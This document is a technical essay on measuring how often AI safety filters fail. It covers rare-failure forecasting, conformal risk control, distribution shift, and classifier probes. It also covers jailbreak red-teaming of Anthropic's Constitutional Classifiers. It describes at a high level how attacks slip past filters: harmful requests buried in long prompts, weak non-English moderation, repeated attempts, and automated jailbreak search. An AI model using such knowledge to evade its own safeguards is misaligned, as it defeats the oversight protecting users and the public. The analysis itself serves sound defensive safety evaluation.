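Missing a harmful output is a worse mistake for the judges than flagging a harmless one, because the missed output stays hidden. If they wrongly flag one harmless output in 10,000, a test of three million will produce about 300 apparent failures, which a second group can check. The judges are also likely to miss more harmful outputs than their usual error rate suggests, because the ones that remain after filtering looked harmless to the classifier, and some of them will look harmless to people too.

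Even a system with a very low proven failure rate can produce many harmful outputs at the scale of a popular chatbot. People now send language models billions of queries a day. If a system receives a billion queries a day and its developers have shown only that it fails less than once in a million, it could produce up to 1,000 harmful outputs daily. To rule out more than about three a day, the developers would need to test it on as many queries as it receives in a day.

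### Forecasting the worst query

A labelled sample that records only whether a failure occurred leaves out how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts may both produce a harmless reply when a tester tries them, although one would lead to harm once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each prompt, which they call the elicitation probability, and use it to predict failures in a much larger deployment. They found that many prompts that seem safe have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

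Most of the risk tends to come from the few prompts most likely to produce harm. The method measures how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of prompts increases, then extrapolates that trend. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 prompts without seeing any harmful replies.

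The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability r into a score, −log(−log r). They assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, one of three that the highest values of a quantity can follow under fairly general conditions. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds then rises linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the size of the deployment.

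To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used some of the prompts as a test set and a separate, larger group to simulate deployment, where they could measure the real maximum. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. When they forecast the risk from 90,000 prompts using 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

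That result is useful for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when forecasting whether a disaster will happen. Across test sets of different sizes, the average error in forecasting the riskiest prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe system.

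The method has two main weaknesses. It relies on ten prompts, so a different test set from the same source can give quite a different line. It also assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, and the forecasts don't cover people who adapt, or uses missing from the test set.

Applying this method to a filtered system would take extra care. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, because they could get that directly from the model's probabilities. If a filter always blocks that sentence, the chance of releasing it is zero for every prompt, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The developer would have to estimate the chance that the model writes any harmful reply the filter accepts,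 which is much harder to calculate.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Estimating even one prompt's risk can take thousands of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safety training. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

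An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, and the count of requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm even if none did. The percentages may therefore be too high, although a model that usually refuses can be expected to comply sometimes.

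Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, to reduce the number of replies they need. They alter the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often, then sample from that version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies sampled.

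Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each appearance then has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the reply appears about 250 times, for a total weight of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the reply.

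The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires the exact probability of each reply under both versions of the model, so outsiders can't use it on a system that returns only text. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, which Angell and colleagues ensure by mixing in some of the original model's behaviour.

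That condition makes the estimate right on average, but any one estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model has a second kind of harmful reply that it also writes once in 10,000 tries, but that the unsafe version writes only once in a million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of these replies, and the estimate will be half the true risk. If a sample does contain one, that reply will have a weight of 100, and the estimate will be far too high. The researchers choose the unsafe version partly to avoid such mismatches, but they can only check it against harmful replies they have found.

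Rewording a request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use. To address this, Angell and colleagues combine their estimates with extreme value theory, and find that they can predict the average and worst risk on requests they haven't tested. Their method also removes the need for the fixed sentences and keywords that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on.

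Neither method gets close to ten nines. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts against at most 90,000 prompts, and Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request. If a twentyfold saving held for much rarer events, it would reduce 30 billion samples to 1.5 billion. The saving could be much larger if an unsafe version closely matched the original model's rare failures, but ordinary sampling couldn't confirm the match.

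A developer using importance sampling on a filtered system would also need a judge other than the filter's own classifier. If the same classifier also judged the outputs at the same threshold, every output that passed the filter would count as harmless, and the estimated failure rate would be exactly zero. Even with a better judge, an unsafe version of the model that mostly produces blatantly harmful outputs would be little help, because the filter would catch nearly all of them. The samples would have to include many of the harmful outputs that the filter misses, and Redwood needed people to find outputs like those.

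## Distribution shift

A measured failure rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs, so it can change when the mix does, even if the generator and the filter stay the same. Suppose a system fails on one in a million everyday questions and on one in a hundred chemistry questions. If one question in 10,000 is about chemistry, the overall failure rate is about one in 500,000. If chemistry students then discover the system and chemistry questions grow to a tenth of the total, the rate rises to about one in 1,000, even though the developer's original measurement was correct for the earlier mix.

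This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in use.

### Four kinds of change

Users may start asking about new subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests guard models, language models used as safety classifiers, on prompts from finance, medicine and law. It scores them by F1, a measure that falls when a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms. A guard trained for these fields scored 93.3%, and the next best, a general-purpose guard called WildGuard, scored 84.4%. Several widely used moderation tools scored below 1%. Some of these, such as Perspective API, are designed to detect abusive comments, so they may not have learned to detect fraud or bad medical advice.

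A new generator may also produce the same kind of harmful content in a different form. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that existing moderation systems had trouble recognising harmful AI-generated images at any threshold, and suggests that these systems learned mainly from real-world pictures. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with the often long, informal and unstructured reasoning that newer language models write before they answer.

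Sometimes the inputs and outputs stay the same but the forbidden set changes. When Anthropic narrowed its biology rule for Fable 5, some correct blocks became false alarms. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a guard for the games platform Roblox, reports that guards with strong results on well-known tests did badly when tested against a more detailed list of harms.

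The same request can arrive in another form, such as a different language, a very long document, program code or a command to a software tool. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a guard on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. Of the roughly 284 harmful replies in each language, the guard missed about 13 in English (4.6%) and 63 in Hindi (22.2%). The conversations were the same, so the difference must come from the language or the quality of the translation.

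### A guarantee that needs the data to stay the same

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing a threshold, with a proof that assumes nothing about how the classifier works or how good it is. The method requires some labelled examples and a loss that never increases as the filter becomes stricter. It also requires the labelled examples and the next, unlabelled one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the whole sequence is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck. Last month's traffic followed by today's is not exchangeable if people have started asking different things.

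For a filter, the loss can be 1 when it accepts a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the failure rate of a system that refuses after a rejection. Let n be the number of labelled examples, R̂(τ) their average loss when the filter rejects any score of τ or more, B the largest possible loss (here 1), and α the highest failure rate the developer will tolerate. The developer uses the highest threshold τ that satisfies

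(n/(n+1))·R̂(τ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

and rejects everything if no threshold does.

With 999 examples, the left-hand side is the number of accepted harmful examples plus one, divided by 1,000. If α is 1%, the filter may therefore accept up to nine harmful examples out of the 999.

The extra one stands for the new, unlabelled output. Suppose the developer could see its label and chose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 outputs was at most α. Because the examples are exchangeable, the new output is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. Since the developer can't see the label, the rule counts the new output as a failure. This can only make the threshold stricter, so the bound still holds.

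Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a model that marks growths in medical images of the gut. They used 1,000 images to set a threshold at which the model should miss at most 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%. Random splitting makes the images used to set the threshold exchangeable with those used to test it, so the test met the conditions the proof requires.

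Even under those conditions, the method can't certify very low rates with little data. If the filter accepts no harmful examples, the left-hand side is still B/(n+1), or 0.001 with 999 examples. With that much data, the filter can meet a target below 0.001 only by rejecting everything. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore assumes that α is greater than 1/(n+1) when it states the theorem. A target of one in a million needs 999,999 labelled examples. This is the sampling problem again, though slightly milder because the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The threshold from one unlucky set can still give a rate above α.

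Other certificates guarantee that the threshold will meet the target with, say, 90% probability, but issuing no threshold also counts as a success. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. In one simulation, the procedure issued a threshold in only 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. The procedure was still valid because it failed in fewer than 0.3% of all trials. Most failures in these simulations were small, typically 4% to 12% above the target. But a developer who has just received a certificate needs to know how often issued certificates are wrong, which the 90% figure doesn't measure.

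### The abstention floor

A developer may care about the share of *released* outputs that are bad, as in a system that resamples. Conformal risk control in its basic form doesn't apply to that share, because a stricter filter can raise it. There is, however, a simple lower limit on how much any filter must reject. If a share μ of the unfiltered outputs are bad and at most α of the released ones may be, the filter must reject at least

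(μ − α)/(1 − α)

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies this to language models that extract names from text. For the largest model, μ was 24%, so with a target of 10% the floor is 15.6%. If 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a perfect filter that rejects 156 of the wrong ones leaves 84 wrong answers among 844, which is just under 10%. For a smaller model with μ at 42%, the floor is 35.6% with the same target. A better classifier can't get below these floors, because the formula already assumes that every rejected answer is wrong.

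Rejecting harmful outputs loses nothing of value, so the minimum rejection rate is mainly useful as a warning that a filter is missing its target. With a base rate of 1% and a target of 0.1%, a filter must reject at least 0.9% of outputs. If the base rate rises to 20%, the minimum rises to 19.9%. A developer who sees the filter still rejecting only 5% then knows that the system has missed its target, without labelling any of the released outputs.

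### How far the failure rate can rise

Once the next input comes from a different distribution, the examples are no longer exchangeable and the conformal guarantee lapses. The damage may still be limited if no input has become much more common. Write P(x) and Q(x) for the old and new probabilities of an input x, and r(x) for the chance that the system fails on it. The old failure rate is the sum of P(x)·r(x) over all inputs, and the new one is the sum of Q(x)·r(x). If no input is more than W times as likely as before, no term in the sum can grow more than W-fold, so

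new failure rate ≤ W × old failure rate

The estimated failure rate of Redwood's original filter was 0.003%. At W = 1,000, meaning that a type of prompt can become up to 1,000 times as common, the rate could rise to 3%. That would happen if every failure came from a type of prompt that made up a thousandth of the old traffic and all of the new. The filter would already have been failing on 3% of those prompts, but they were too rare to raise the overall rate above 0.003%. The rate could also fall if the new prompts are easier than the old ones.

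Christiano wanted extra nines of reliability as a margin against this kind of change. But if an input never occurred under the old distribution, W is infinite and there is no bound. A classifier tested only on English might catch every harmful output in English but miss all of them in Hindi, and more English test examples would never reveal this.

A different bound holds even when some inputs are entirely new. If new kinds of input make up at most 1% of the traffic and the rest is as before, the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses both kinds of bound to limit how often a classifier declines to answer. An extra percentage point matters little when the target is 10%, but it allows a failure rate of 0.003% to rise more than 300-fold, so even a small amount of new traffic can undo a very strong guarantee.

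Neither bound helps if the rule changes, because the system can then fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that turn a question into a database query and decline to answer when unsure. Developers usually count a query as correct if it returns the same table as a reference query on one sample database, but a query with a different meaning can pass this check by coincidence. Liu and colleagues used the check to certify a 10% risk of wrong answers. When two database experts judged the same answers to the same questions, the risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. A safety filter has the same problem if its developer calibrates it on an automatic judge's labels and then describes the result as a bound on real harm.

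Experiments on filtering wrong answers show that certified thresholds can fail when the inputs change. Balaji calibrated thresholds on school mathematics problems, with the models' own error rate as the target, then used them unchanged on science, common-sense and logic questions. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In the median case, it was 94% of the error rate with no filter, so the filter barely helped. Kotte also moved thresholds between datasets, and 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the 10% target. This was predictable from the abstention floor. The models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new datasets, so any filter that met the target would have had to reject at least a third to four-fifths of the answers, depending on the dataset.

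### Testing guards on unfamiliar data

Safety classifiers also do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, about half of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal calculations. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual, the main classifier scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead tested it on each dataset after training on the other 17, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means it put 22 times as many pairs in the wrong order (8.8% instead of 0.4%). Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

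The classifiers seem to have partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier could label an office email harmless from its layout alone. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Some of the measured drop may come from combining scores from separately trained classifiers, which may not be on the same scale. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets of more than one type, by as much as 25 points. Several standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

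A classifier can fail just because its input is long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes, small classifiers that read the internal calculations of the model they monitor. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It made long test prompts by placing a short harmful request before, after or in the middle of a large amount of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

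| Probe | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Sum of the highest single-token scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

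Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short attack, because a hundred harmful tokens barely change the mean score of 900,000 tokens. Using the highest single-token scores catches the attack but causes more false alarms on long harmless prompts, which have many more chances to contain a token that looks suspicious. The probe that averages over ten tokens at a time avoids most errors of both kinds, even though it was trained without long prompts. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

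Kramár and colleagues could design that solution because they knew long prompts were coming, but it didn't help with every kind of shift. The same ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and no classifier they tried was best on every test. A larger classifier may handle changes in the form of prompts better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the team prompted to act as a classifier, missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones. The smaller Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones.

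More capable classifiers don't seem to close the gap between languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems, ranging from a simple word list to two recent guard models, in eleven languages. They used harmful and harmless messages that look alike, such as the same slur in an attack and in a friendly exchange within the group it targets. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse at telling the two apart than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

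A developer who watches only false alarms may not notice that a classifier works poorly in some languages. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system understands worst can appear to be the most fairly treated by that measure. A classifier that flags almost nothing in Arabic raises few false alarms there, so Arabic speakers will have little reason to complain about wrongful blocks.

Other tests are more encouraging. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some topics from a guard's training data and found that it still recognised most harmful prompts about them. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. *PolicyMem* (2026) trained a classifier on four of five lists of forbidden categories and tested it on the fifth, holding out each list in turn. On the same ranking measure as Fomin, the average fell only from 95.8% to 93.0%.

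These results suggest that guards learn something general about harm. However, the prompts on the missing topics came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so their style was familiar. Fomin changed the source and found a larger drop. A fall from 95.8% to 93.0% is modest by the usual standards of machine learning, but it means that the share of pairs in the wrong order rose by two-thirds, from 4.2% to 7.0%.

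### Recalibrating and reweighting

After a shift, operators can label some new examples and set the threshold again. If the new examples are exchangeable with the traffic that follows, the conformal guarantee holds again until the next shift. Retraining can also improve the classifier. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained on 386,661 examples in nine languages that did 31% better on multilingual tests than its English predecessor. In both cases, someone has to notice the shift first, and the filter runs without a guarantee until the new labels arrive.

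When a rule changes, developers could give the guard the new rule in writing, but training on written rules seems to have a limited effect. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written rules to a guard's training data raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test that used the same kind of rules, but barely changed its scores on two other tests.

If developers know how much more common each input has become, they can reuse their old labels by giving more weight to the examples that resemble the new traffic. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the conformal guarantee still holds with this weighting, but it can require far more labelled examples. If W is the largest weight and B is the largest unweighted loss, a weighted loss can be as large as W·B, so the last term of the calibration rule becomes W·B/(n+1). With B = 1, W = 1,000 and 999 examples, that term alone equals 1, so the bound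 gives no information. To certify a failure rate of 0.1% after such a shift, the developer would need at least 999,999 labelled examples.

Another version of the method sets a separate threshold for each new input, which is stricter the more common that input has become. With 999 old examples and a target of 1%, it rejects any input that is more than about ten times as likely as before, even if the filter made no mistakes on the old examples. It always rejects an input that never occurred before. This version assumes that the correct labels haven't changed and that the developer knows how much more or less likely each input has become. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating this with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, but leave a full study to future work.

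### Rejecting what is unfamiliar

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea of rejecting unfamiliar inputs, and need no limit on W. Their method, Rejectron, uses labelled examples from the old distribution and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new one. It first trains a classifier in the ordinary way. It then searches the same family of classifiers for a second one that agrees with the first on the old examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. The method declines to classify any input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such second classifier remains.

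In their proof, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the family contains a classifier that is always right. This perfect classifier is a possible rival because it agrees with the trained one on all the old examples, which the trained one fits without error. If the trained classifier were still making many mistakes on the new inputs, the perfect one would disagree with it there, and the search would have found a rival. So when the search stops, few mistakes can be left, whatever the new inputs are.

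A guarantee of few errors is much weaker than a guarantee of none. The error bound is roughly 2√(8d·ln(2n)/n), where n is the number of examples of each kind and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. For a very simple family (d = 10) and a million examples, the bound is about 7%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families no method can do better than a constant multiple of √(d/n), so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than the family in this example, so the formula gives no useful bound for them.

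The method also puts no absolute limit on how many new inputs it rejects. When the old and new inputs have nothing in common, it may reject all the new ones. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and then included capitals in the new inputs. A version of the method rejected mostly capitals, which was right because the classifier had never seen any. A chatbot using the method might refuse most of its users in a new country. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where rejections would fall unevenly on different groups of people, and recommend collecting more varied training data instead.

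Rejectron also needs to see the new inputs in a batch, because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it thousands of times, and each copy looks normal by itself. A chatbot has to answer at once, so it could use the method only afterwards, for example to review each day's traffic at night. That would help the developers find a shift, but the harmful outputs would already have reached users.

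### Learning from feedback

Online methods adjust the threshold continuously, tightening the filter when recent outputs include more errors than the target allows and loosening it when they include fewer. Kotte tested one such method on data that changed gradually. A fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and the adjustable one in 1 of 25. On the abrupt transfers between datasets, however, the adjustable threshold missed the target for released answers in 14 of 16 cases at every adjustment speed Kotte tried, just as the fixed one had.

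Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, prove a guarantee for a system that learns only from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It holds even if an opponent chooses each question after studying the system's earlier answers. After T questions, the number of bad answers exceeds the number permitted by at most a multiple of √T. If that multiple were 1, a million questions could produce 1,000 bad answers too many, which is only 0.1% of the total, but all 1,000 could come in the first hour after a shift. The guarantee therefore suits low-stakes decisions, as does Christiano's bound, which also grows with √T.

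Users are also a poor source of feedback on harmful outputs. They may well flag a wrong answer to a history question, but someone who asked for instructions for a weapon and received them is more likely to click thumbs-up.

Kotte proves that feedback on released outputs alone cannot provide the stronger guarantee that the error rate among those outputs stays below the target at all times under any shift, because the data can change just before the next release without the system having seen any sign of it. A monitor that also learned whether each rejected answer was right stayed within the target in all 16 transfers, and it still released 65% to 97% of the answers on tasks where the target was achievable. A safety team could label rejected outputs without exposing users to them. But it would need a reliable label for every output, and the classifier was built to avoid that expense.

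## Adversarial inputs

People who want harmful outputs cause a distribution shift on purpose. When ordinary users start asking about something new, they aren't thinking about the filter, so the new inputs may be harder or easier to classify. An adversary looks for inputs on which the system fails, then keeps using them.

Suppose a filter fails on only one odd phrasing, which ordinary users type once in a trillion requests. The average failure rate is one in a trillion, but anyone who finds the phrasing can make the system fail every time. The limit on how far a shift in inputs can raise the failure rate doesn't help here, because it depends on how much more common an input can become, and an adversary can send nothing but that phrasing.

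### A lower bound on the loss

Amer and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. Let α be the share of all uses that an adversary makes, σ the chance that such a use gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. If no use has a negative loss, then

expected loss per use ≥ α·σ·λ

A share α·σ of uses cause a loss of at least λ each, and the rest cause a loss of at least zero, so the average loss is at least α·σ·λ. This bound doesn't depend on the filter's average error on ordinary outputs, so reducing that error without making attacks harder doesn't change the bound.

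Suppose a chatbot handles a billion requests a day and adversaries make one in ten million of them. If one in 100 adversarial requests succeeds, adversaries make 100 requests a day and succeed once on average. If each success does at least $1 million of damage, the expected damage per request is at least 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² × $1,000,000, or a tenth of a cent, which adds up to at least $1 million a day.

An ordinary test would probably miss this. A random sample of three million of the day's requests has about a 26% chance of including one from an adversary, and a 0.3% chance of including a successful one. If the system never fails on ordinary requests, the test will almost certainly find no failures. The developer can then say, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below one in a million. This is true, since the actual rate is one in a billion, but it gives no indication of the $1 million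 lost each day.

Amer and colleagues assume values for α, σ and λ rather than deriving them, and a developer will rarely know any of the three. The inequality also holds for simple rules that a short program could enforce perfectly, if the filter in use enforces them badly. A sound filter makes σ zero for every adversary, but finding that σ is zero for one adversary doesn't show that the filter is sound, because a more patient or better-informed adversary might succeed.

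An adversary whose attempt is blocked can try again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a bypass of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that Anthropic's retrained classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After 300 tries, the chance would be 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the features that expose one will often expose the next, and the company can close an account that keeps triggering the classifier. Still, a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts may stop a much smaller share of attackers.

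The loss λ can vary too, because some attacks that get past a classifier also make the generator less capable. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer a set of difficult science questions normally and under two kinds of attack. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other, so a dangerous answer obtained this way may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two attacks worrying, because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce the model's ability less.

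### What counts as a universal jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. The most dangerous jailbreaks work on many questions. Someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to a series of questions, and would have to find a new jailbreak for each one if every jailbreak worked only once. A jailbreak that works on nearly all of them takes effort to find only the first time. If its discoverer publishes it, σ rises for everyone who reads about it, and α may also rise because misuse has become easy.

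Cunningham and colleagues define a *universal jailbreak* as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a field, which in their case is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To test a system, they give attackers eight forbidden questions and grade the answers automatically. Language models first list the important points for each question, based on the answer from a model without safeguards. An attacker's answer counts as harmful if it covers at least half as many of these points as the unguarded model's answer does. They call a method that gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions a *high-risk vulnerability*.

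When the same researchers report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of their final system, they use a stricter standard than their definition. They mean that no single method got harmful answers to all eight questions. One method got them to six or seven, which is a majority, so it would seem to be universal under the definition if it worked consistently. The report is accurate as long as readers know which standard applies.

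### The 2025 system

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers probably have the strongest published record of any filter against determined attackers. They are named after their "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. The list allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write large numbers of example prompts and replies. The developers translate some of these into other languages and rewrite others to resemble known attacks, then train the classifiers on the results. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, the developers can revise the list and generate new examples.

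Anthropic's prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it was too strict and needed too much computing power to release. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer every question, and no participant claimed it in two months. The company then built a version that needed less computing power, though still 23.7% more than the unguarded model. This version refused 0.38 percentage points more of users' ordinary conversations, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both figures describe this later version, which the participants never attacked, although they are often quoted alongside the 3,000 hours.

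Anthropic tested the version that uses less compute on 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. This average has the same weakness as an average over ordinary traffic, because the attacks were fixed and could not change in response to a block.

The public challenge in February 2025 let participants adapt their attacks. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 conversations with a guarded model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the next two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline, partly because that entrant had fed the model pieces of the final answer. The other two also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's criteria for a universal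 jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and trained the classifiers on what it learned. But real attackers also have advantages, because they have no deadline and don't have to report what they find.

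### The 2026 systems

In the follow-up work, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and compared it with three newer ones. The first replaced separate checks on the question and the answer with an *exchange classifier*, which reads them together. The second added a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The third used a probe for the first check and, for the second check, combined the probe's score with a larger classifier's.

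| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods answering all eight questions | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

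The final system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude. This leaves developers little financial reason to switch it off, which eases one of the worries about the original argument for filters.

The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic says the final rate of 0.05% is an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 points measured in 2025. But the rebuilt version of the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that rate the drop would be about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs just before it.

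Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. That is the lowest rate per attempt of the four systems, but the counts are small. If the final system were as easy to attack as the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were as easy to attack as the two-stage exchange classifier, a result at least this good would occur about half the time. The tests also differed in that the classifiers guarded different Claude models, and the team changed four of the eight questions and restructured the rewards before testing the last two systems.

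The evidence that the newer systems are harder to beat is encouraging but fairly weak. There is much better evidence that they are at least about as hard to beat as the older ones, at a small fraction of the cost.

### What a clean search can establish

The rule of three gives a rough upper limit on how often attackers could find a universal jailbreak after a search has found none. It assumes that each hour of attack has the same small chance of success. If nobody succeeds in 3,000 hours, a rate of one discovery every 1,000 hours is still consistent with the data at the 95% level. The single success in 3,700 hours of the public challenge therefore doesn't conflict with the prototype's clean record, even if the two systems were equally strong.

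By the same calculation, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak are consistent with a rate of one every 580 hours, which ten people could work in less than two weeks. The final system may well be much harder to break than that, but this record alone doesn't show that it is.

The calculation is crude because it treats all hours as equal, though a specialist's hundredth hour is worth more than a newcomer's first. The participants also may not resemble the people a developer fears. For example, nobody in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage exchange classifier in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

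The UK's AI Security Institute has since reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Once a program can search for attacks, human hours are no longer a good measure of how difficult an attack is. An attacker can buy more computing power far more easily than they can recruit another 300 skilled people, and a program can keep trying after a week of refusals, when people might give up.

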